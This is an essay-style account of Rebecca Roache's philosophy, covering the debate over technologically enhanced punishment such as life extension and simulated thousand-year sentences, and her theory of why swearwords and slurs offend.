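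In reply, Roache said that she did not support an "eye for an eye". She assumed that the harshest current sentences could become more unpleasant before they became inhumane, and technology might help to fill this "humanity gap". But if the gap exists, a government could fill much of it with smaller cells and duller food, so the robots and the monotonous prisons add little to Wallace's list. Longer lives and uploading differ from older punishments because they could make a sentence last 1,000 years. This raises the new question of whether conditions that are humane for thirty years are still humane for three hundred.

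In Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies argued that a sentence more than ten times the length of an average life would be grossly inhumane, and that many prisoners would want to kill themselves. He also objected to drugs that slow the experience of time, because a prisoner whose thoughts sped up while the world did not would be isolated with those thoughts, which he considered a form of psychological torture. At Bostrom's millionfold speed, a one-minute visit would feel like nearly two years to the prisoner. A simulated prison could avoid this isolation by running as fast as the prisoner's thoughts, but Davies expected a thousand years of simulated labour to cause severe psychological damage too.

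Sandberg, who was by then working with Roache on the subject, answered that whether such a life is worth living is largely an empirical question. He said that people adapt to bad circumstances better than we expect and find hope even in small things. Davies said he would revise his view if the evidence went against him. They agreed that a sentence of several centuries might become permissible once people normally lived that long. But Sandberg did not want harsher prisons. He thought rehabilitation and keeping dangerous people away from the public were more plausible aims than retribution, and neither requires extra suffering.

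### The interview and the clarification

Ross Andersen of the online magazine *Aeon* interviewed Roache, Sandberg and Maslen in January 2014, and the interview appeared that March. According to an extract in Gizmodo Australia, Andersen asked whether it would be unethical to make someone experience a 1,000-year sentence. Roache said one could imagine a pill that did this, but that many people consider any tinkering with the brain unacceptably invasive. She then asked whether imprisonment seems humane only because it is familiar, and suggested that locking someone up for most of the only life they will ever have might be worse than altering their brain and setting them free. She said the aim was to look at today's punishments "through the lens of the future".

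This is a better reason for speculating about punishment than the chance that anyone will build the technology. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) later distinguished speculation used in this way, to look at present problems afresh, from speculation with no practical aim.

The press was more interested in the pill. Gawker took the last two words of its headline, *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, from *Aeon*'s introduction. The Daily Mail described Roache as a scientist, and a story spread that she led a laboratory team developing these punishments. Someone on Twitter compared her to Josef Mengele, the Nazi doctor who experimented on prisoners at Auschwitz.

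In *The future of punishment*, a clarification published the same month, Roache said that she endorsed none of the methods. She was a philosopher assessing ideas and was not in charge of anyone. She cited her 2008 paper as evidence that she thought future technologies need ethical assessment before they arrive. She also worried that governments might adopt such technologies without thinking.

Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, did not accept this defence. He did not object to discussing dangerous technologies in advance, but he thought the original post gave the case for harsher punishment and almost nothing against it. He also mocked Roache's claim to have rejected life extension in the interview. She had said that most people on death row ask for life imprisonment instead, so extending a prisoner's life might make the punishment more lenient. Schulman asked how a longer sentence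 could be more lenient than a shorter one.

Whether extending a prisoner's life in prison would harm them depends on what would otherwise happen to them. For someone who will never be released, the alternative is death, and the appeals from death row suggest that many would choose to live longer in prison. Someone due for release at 57 would lose centuries of freedom. Roache's point is therefore sound for whole life prisoners, but not for the couple whose sentences prompted her post, since they might have been released.

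Schulman was largely right about the tone of the post. Roache had asked how we can ensure that such criminals "are sufficiently punished", and in the comments she referred to "my proposals". Hostile readings also began well before the Daily Mail covered the story. In the month of the post, Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) warned that states soon apply methods designed for the worst offenders to anyone without power, while BioEdge credited her with a more imaginative approach than the death penalty. But the comments also support her account. She told Wallace that she would not advocate any method that turned out to be inhumane, though she did advocate the debate. When a reader of the clarification quoted her original wording, she accepted the criticism and said the post was "much more emotional" than her usual writing.

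In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, Maslen (2015) argued that idealised technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but not practical recommendations, a distinction that helps to explain what went wrong. Imagining a perfectly safe pill against fatigue may help us understand a surgeon's obligations, but a hospital cannot use it to decide what to do about modafinil, a real wakefulness drug with side effects. Roache began her post with two real prisoners and asked what could be done about them, so she seemed to be looking for recommendations. The clarification used the same inventions to raise theoretical questions instead.

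### What a retributivist has to accept

The most important of these questions concerns proportionality. In *More cyborg justice*, an April 2014 interview with a blogger, Roache said that this question had not been clear to her when she wrote the original post. Retributivists hold that a punishment should fit the crime. Some crimes deprive the victim of more than any humane punishment could take from the criminal, so a humane legal system cannot punish them proportionately. Roache was initially inclined to think that if technology could make punishments more severe without making them inhumane, pure retributivists would be committed to using it. She was not a pure retributivist herself.

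To show that the prison sentence in the original case was too lenient, Roache imagined offering people a choice between the child's fate and thirty years in prison. If the two were equally bad, we would expect people to split about evenly, but she thought nobody would choose the child's fate.

This shows that the sentence did not match the crime, but a retributivist need not require one that does. Proportionality may require only that worse crimes receive heavier punishments, in which case the worst murders should receive the heaviest humane sentence, however far it falls short of what the victim suffered. Wallace had said much the same in his comment. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, suggests another reply. Extreme examples test a moral principle only if we assume that it applies in extreme circumstances, and that assumption needs a justification. A retributivist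 could say that ideas of fair sentencing developed for people who live about eighty years and whose minds don't run on computers.

Roache also defended the idea of desert. If we cared only about preventing crime, we might frame innocent people to deter others, or imprison maltreated children who have a gene associated with later antisocial behaviour. Such policies are abhorrent, she argued, because these people have done nothing to deserve punishment. She concluded that even people who punish for the sake of good consequences rely on desert.

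The examples show that we should not punish the innocent, but this is less than she needs, because someone can accept it and still deny that the guilty ought to suffer for its own sake. On that view, guilt permits the state to punish, but the only reason to do so is to protect people or reform the offender. Roache also argued that retribution responds to criminals as rational agents rather than using them as a means to an end, and that it may prevent vigilantism by satisfying the public's desire to see offenders punished. But the vigilantism argument is about consequences, so a pure retributivist could not rely on it.

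By this point she was also considering technologies that would make punishment shorter. She imagined a drug that made criminals feel intense empathy for their victims and remorse for their crimes. If the experience was unpleasant enough to satisfy retributivists, it might replace decades in prison, and offenders could perhaps choose between the two. She was not certain that this would be more humane, but she found it "quite horrifying" that the existing system can imprison very young people until they die.

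She planned to develop these ideas with Sandberg and Maslen in a paper called "Cyborg Justice: Punishment in the Age of Transformative Technology". Some of the problems it raises would arise even if nobody set out to change punishment. If phones became implants, for example, prisons that ban phones would have to choose between allowing the implants and operating on prisoners without their consent. According to *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment*, Practical Ethics' account of a talk the three gave at the Uehiro Centre, they also suggested that society might come to regard longer lives as mandatory. Refusing prisoners life-extending treatment could then be like denying them medical care.

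Neither the paper nor a book based on it seems to have come out. When The Long and Short interviewed Roache at Royal Holloway for *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment*, she was still giving talks on the subject but had not finished the paper. "Really it's a book," she said. The Next Web reprinted the interview in May 2018 as *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment*. In the interview, Roache said that the research had challenged her earlier view of retribution as "old testament", and that she did not think we could get away from the idea of desert. She was less sure what society wants prison to achieve, since everyone knows that it does not stop people offending, yet we keep sending them there.

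## Why swearing offends

The book that Roache did finish is about swearing. The idea came from a joke paper by two American computer scientists, which repeated the sentence "Get me off your fucking mailing list" over and over and was formatted like real research. They sent it to people who spammed them. A journal that would publish anything for a fee accepted it, and the story made the news. Roache recalled in a 2025 interview with the podcast *Examining Ethics* that many reports put asterisks in the swearword, though the one she read also printed a screenshot showing it in full. She wondered how the asterisks seemed to make the word less offensive when every reader knew what it was. She found that philosophers had written very little about swearing, and she planned an article or two until Nigel Warburton, who hosts the podcast *Philosophy Bites*, suggested a book. She has also discussed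 swearing on his podcast.

Roache lectured on swearing in Oxford in February 2015 (Roache, 2015), then set out her theory in "Naughty Words", an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*. Some references date the essay to 2018, but the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Naughty words What makes swear words so offensive?* (2016) announced it in February 2016. Oxford University Press published her book, *For F\*ck's Sake: Why Swearing Is Shocking, Rude, and Fun*, in November 2023.

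### Same meaning, different effect

What a word refers to cannot be enough to make it offensive, because "shit" and "faeces" refer to the same thing but only "shit" would offend in a job interview. *The Offensive, Terrible, Joyful Truth about Swearing*, Andy Lamey's review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes one of Roache's examples, in which a waiter in an expensive restaurant drops a fork and says "shit". The diners may be offended, but they probably don't picture him defecating, as they might well do if he told them he was going for a shit.

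Swearwords may offend because of their connotations, the feelings and associations they carry. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that we automatically recall a swearword's meaning, including its connotations, so hearing it forces something unpleasant on our attention. Roache replies that people's emotional responses to swearing vary too much for this to be right. In parts of Scotland, for example, "cunt" can be a term of endearment. Pinker could say that the word has different connotations there, but we would then need to know how a word gets its connotations.

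### Offence escalation

Roache explains why swearing offends through a process she calls offence escalation, which begins with somebody disliking a word, perhaps only mildly. In one of her examples, a new colleague calls Rebecca "Rachel". It is an ordinary mistake, and she is at most slightly irritated. She corrects him, so he now knows that she dislikes it, and she knows that he knows. If he does it again the next day, he has either forgotten or not bothered to remember, which is worse. When he calls her "Rachel" a third time, with a smile, she has good reason to doubt his goodwill and takes offence, even though "Rachel" is a respectable name.

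In the extract from "Naughty Words" in Hot Air's *What makes swear words so offensive?* (2016), Roache puts most weight on the difference between using a disliked word unwittingly and knowingly. But whether Rebecca takes offence depends on what she believes the colleague knows, while whether he deserves her anger depends on what he actually knows, and she may be wrong about that. If he remembers her name and is needling her, but she thinks he is forgetful, he is being unkind even though she is not offended. If he really is forgetful but she thinks he is doing it on purpose, she is offended although he has done little wrong.

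A word has to offend a whole community, not just one person, to be a swearword. Roache explains in *(Don’t) Watch Your Tongue*, an excerpt from the book, that nobody then needs to correct the speaker, because everyone already knows which words people generally dislike and knows that everyone else knows. A speaker can therefore offend a room full of strangers without knowing their personal tastes. The word "book" could not offend them this way, because nobody expects strangers to dislike it.

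The process can also explain how two words for the same thing come to differ so much in offensiveness. If people slightly prefer one word for excrement to another in company, considerate speakers will switch to the preferred word. After that, anyone who still uses the other word is more likely to be inconsiderate, so hearers like it even less, and considerate speakers have more reason to avoid it. A small preference can grow into a large difference this way.

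### Foreign speakers, friends and empty rooms

A student who has learned English from films might tell her host's grandmother that the weather is "shit", thinking it simply means "bad". The grandmother may wince because she dislikes the word, but on Roache's account she has no reason to doubt the student's goodwill if she can tell from the student's accent that she probably doesn't know it is rude. If the student sounded like a native speaker, the grandmother would probably be offended until somebody explained. Such mistakes are likely, since Jay and Janschewitz (2008), in *The pragmatics of swearing*, report that native and non-native speakers differ in how offensive they judge swearing to be. Native speakers can also misjudge their company. Roache describes someone who swears because they wrongly think everyone is relaxed about it, and is then horrified. She calls this rude but not disrespectful.

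Friends who swear together set their own expectations. If they all know that none of them minds a word, there is no dislike to escalate. But Roache also thinks that swearing can bring friends closer, because the speaker trusts the listener to see that the rudeness is affectionate. The word must therefore stay somewhat rude, since saying an inoffensive word like "book" requires no such trust. The friends must know that other people dislike the word and that this doesn't matter between them.

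Someone who stubs a toe and swears in an empty house offends nobody, because there is no hearer to draw conclusions. Offence escalation explains this, but not why the person swears. For that, Roache relies on psychology. Swearing can be automatic speech, like counting or reciting the days of the week, and some people who can no longer hold a conversation after a stroke can still swear. In *Rebecca Roache On Swearing and Philosophy*, an interview with Maclean, she cited the linguist Geoffrey Nunberg's idea that swearing can be more like a scream than an utterance. She has also noted that, in British broadcasters' surveys, the public is more forgiving of people who swear in pain or surprise. This fits her theory well, because a word someone could hardly help saying is poor evidence of what they think of us.

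### Why sex, excretion and religion?

In "Naughty Words", Roache admitted that offence escalation did not explain why swearwords come from taboo topics and have a particular sort of sound. "Rachel" can become offensive, but it does not become a swearword. In the book she explains the role of taboo topics. Sex, excretion and religion make whole communities uncomfortable, so everyone already knows that words for them are widely disliked, and escalation can start immediately.

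Roache does not think the topics themselves cause the offence. A new parent can say the baby has "soiled herself" without upsetting anyone, because the euphemism shows that the parent knows the subject is unpleasant. A speaker who dwells on the subject with relish may offend even in polite words.

Another advantage of taboo words is that breaking taboos is fun and everybody knows it. Sometimes there is a good reason to break one, as when a doctor asks a stranger about their bowels or someone yells at colleagues because the building is on fire. Without such a reason, hearers will suspect that the speaker is having fun at their expense. That suspicion makes swearing more shocking and therefore more fun, which gives hearers more reason to be suspicious.

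Different taboos produce different swearwords. Lamey points out that French speakers in Quebec swear by the tabernacle, while the Dutch use the names of diseases. But taboos do not explain everything. "Cunt" is much more offensive than "twat", although they have the same meaning, and Roache thinks there may be no satisfying explanation because our conventions are partly arbitrary. This concession is reasonable, because if small preferences reinforce themselves, an early difference that nobody noticed could have a large effect centuries later. Roache claims only that taboos caused these words to become swearwords, and leaves open whether a word with no taboo meaning could count as one.

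Swearing can amuse people for some of the same reasons that it offends them. In *Why Is Swearing (Sometimes) Funny?*, Roache (2025) borrows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that people who behave offensively become unpredictable. This frightens us if we feel threatened, but otherwise wondering what will happen next adds to the fun. She cites an experiment in which psychologists gave students a dollar coin with a note, and the students who could not make sense of the note enjoyed the gift more. That is evidence that uncertainty can increase pleasure, though receiving a dollar is very different from hearing someone swear, as in her example of the late Prince Philip swearing at a photographer.

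### Feeling, prohibition and punishment

A common view in the philosophy of language is that swearwords express feelings without describing anything. "The dog is on the sofa" and "the fucking dog is on the sofa" are true in the same circumstances. The extra word shows that the speaker is annoyed, much as "ouch" shows that someone is in pain. This view easily explains the waiter's fork, and it explains swearing when alone better than Roache's theory does. But it does not explain why swearing offends, since "ouch" also expresses a feeling and offends nobody, while "what a fucking lovely day" expresses pleasure and could still offend people at a funeral. To explain the difference, we have to add that people dislike the word in that setting and that the speaker knows it. The two views are therefore compatible if this one is about what swearwords mean and Roache's is about why they offend.

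Another possibility is that swearwords offend because society prohibits them. Roache (2015), in *Are there any powerful swear words left?*, quoted Feinberg's remark that swearwords' power comes from a tension between "powerful taboo and universal readiness to disobey". This is close to her own view, but breaking a prohibition is not enough to cause offence. The foreign student broke the same prohibition a native speaker would have, and the grandmother forgave her. People can also be offensive without breaking any rules. Roache imagines a host who lays out elaborate cutlery to humiliate a guest who has never been to a formal dinner.

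On either view, a swearword should lose its force if people use it so freely that others stop minding. Roache thought this might be happening to "fuck", which British research had found to be less shocking than before. She was not worried, because the word was still unacceptable in some settings, such as when a doctor tells a patient that they are dying, and because people who want to shock can always find another taboo.

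Stapleton, Beers Fägersten and colleagues (2022), in *The power of swearing*, agree with Roache that the power of swearing is not in the words themselves, but suggest that it comes from childhood, when adults punish children for swearing and the words become associated with that experience. This could explain why a swearword has an effect even when the speaker is alone. It explains offence less well. A listener who hears a parrot swear may feel a jolt left over from childhood, but has no reason to suspect the parrot of ill will.

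### When swearing is wrong

According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *On Swearing (lecture by Rebecca Roache)*, Roache began her 2015 lecture by asking whether there was anything wrong with "this fucking question" and whether replacing some of the letters with asterisks made it any better. Her answer to both was essentially no.

Roache thinks swearing is wrong when it is disrespectful, but not in itself. Whether it is disrespectful depends on how and where people swear and whom they address. Few people mind hearing that it is a fucking lovely day, but "fuck you" is roughly a declaration of contempt. If a babysitter said it to a toddler, Roache would worry about more than the babysitter's manners. She thinks etiquette and morality are on a continuum, since manners are partly a way of showing respect. For the same reason, she thinks it can be wrong not to swear. Someone who joins a group of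 friends who swear a lot and stiffly avoids every swearword may spoil the evening for everyone.

Deciding whose preferences count is harder. Roache finds some truth in the idea, from the linguists Keith Allan and Kate Burridge, that standards of politeness are mainly those of the middle classes. If so, a middle-class visitor who takes offence at the language in a working-class pub may be applying the wrong standard.

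In *What's Wrong With Swearing?*, Malik and Ryan (2025) argue instead that swearing triggers fast, automatic mental processes in hearers and inhibits reflection, so imposing it on people disrespects their autonomy. But a joke or a sudden burst of music also triggers an automatic reaction, and we don't usually think a busker disrespects anyone's autonomy. Swearing seems different mainly because many people would rather not hear it and the speaker knows this, which brings us back to Roache's explanation.

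In the lecture, Roache thought that asterisks made a question no better, but in 2025 she said that they do seem to make swearwords less offensive. These views are compatible. If there was nothing wrong with the uncensored word, there was nothing for the asterisks to correct. They may still reduce offence, as a euphemism does, because readers can see that the writer has thought about people who dislike the word. This also explains why asterisks do little for "f\*\*\* you", where they soften the word but not the contempt.

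### Slurs and a dispute about quotation

Slurs are also taboo, but Roache thinks they are wrong for a different reason. "Fuck you" insults one person, whereas a racial slur insults that person for belonging to a group, and so insults the whole group, usually one with a history of oppression. In the *Examining Ethics* interview, she said that "Tory" sometimes sounds like a slur too, but against a group that has not been oppressed.

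According to Lamey, Roache denies that slurs owe their offensiveness to offence escalation. She argues that using the n-word was wrong even when white people could say it in polite society without other white people objecting. She also thinks it is wrong for racists to use slurs among themselves in private, but not for friends to swear in private.

Some swearwords are close to slurs. The New European's *Everyday philosophy* discusses Roache's chapter on "cunt" and "cocksucker", which got their power from disgust at women's bodies and at gay sex. She hopes people can gradually free such words from prejudice by using them without it, as some Scots already do with "cunt", though she accepts that this can backfire.

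Lamey admired the book but disagreed with Roache about quoting slurs. In 2020 Michael McConnell, a law professor at Stanford, read aloud a quotation containing the n-word in class, and his students and dean condemned him. Roache generally thinks that mentioning an offensive word is less serious than using it. But Roache, who is white, never spells out the n-word, because she believes that black people have the same emotional response whether it is used or mentioned. Lamey replied that black people are divided on the issue. The law professor Randall Kennedy, for example, argues that a strict ban on quoting the word treats black students as fragile and prepares them badly for cases in which it is part of the evidence. Lamey also thought that Roache had departed from her own principles, because if slurs offend by expressing contempt, a quotation that expresses none should be much less offensive.

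Roache does not seem to have replied in print to this last objection, but offence escalation gives her an answer. Suppose a white lecturer knows that many of his black students hate hearing the word even in quotation, and they know that he knows. If he says it when "the n-word" would do just as well, they have some reason to think he doesn't mind upsetting them. He has been inconsiderate, like someone who swears at a funeral, but he has not expressed contempt for black people, as a racist using the word would. This answer does not support an absolute ban, because Roache accepts that a good enough reason can justify breaking a taboo, and a lecturer preparing students for a trial that depends on the word may have one.
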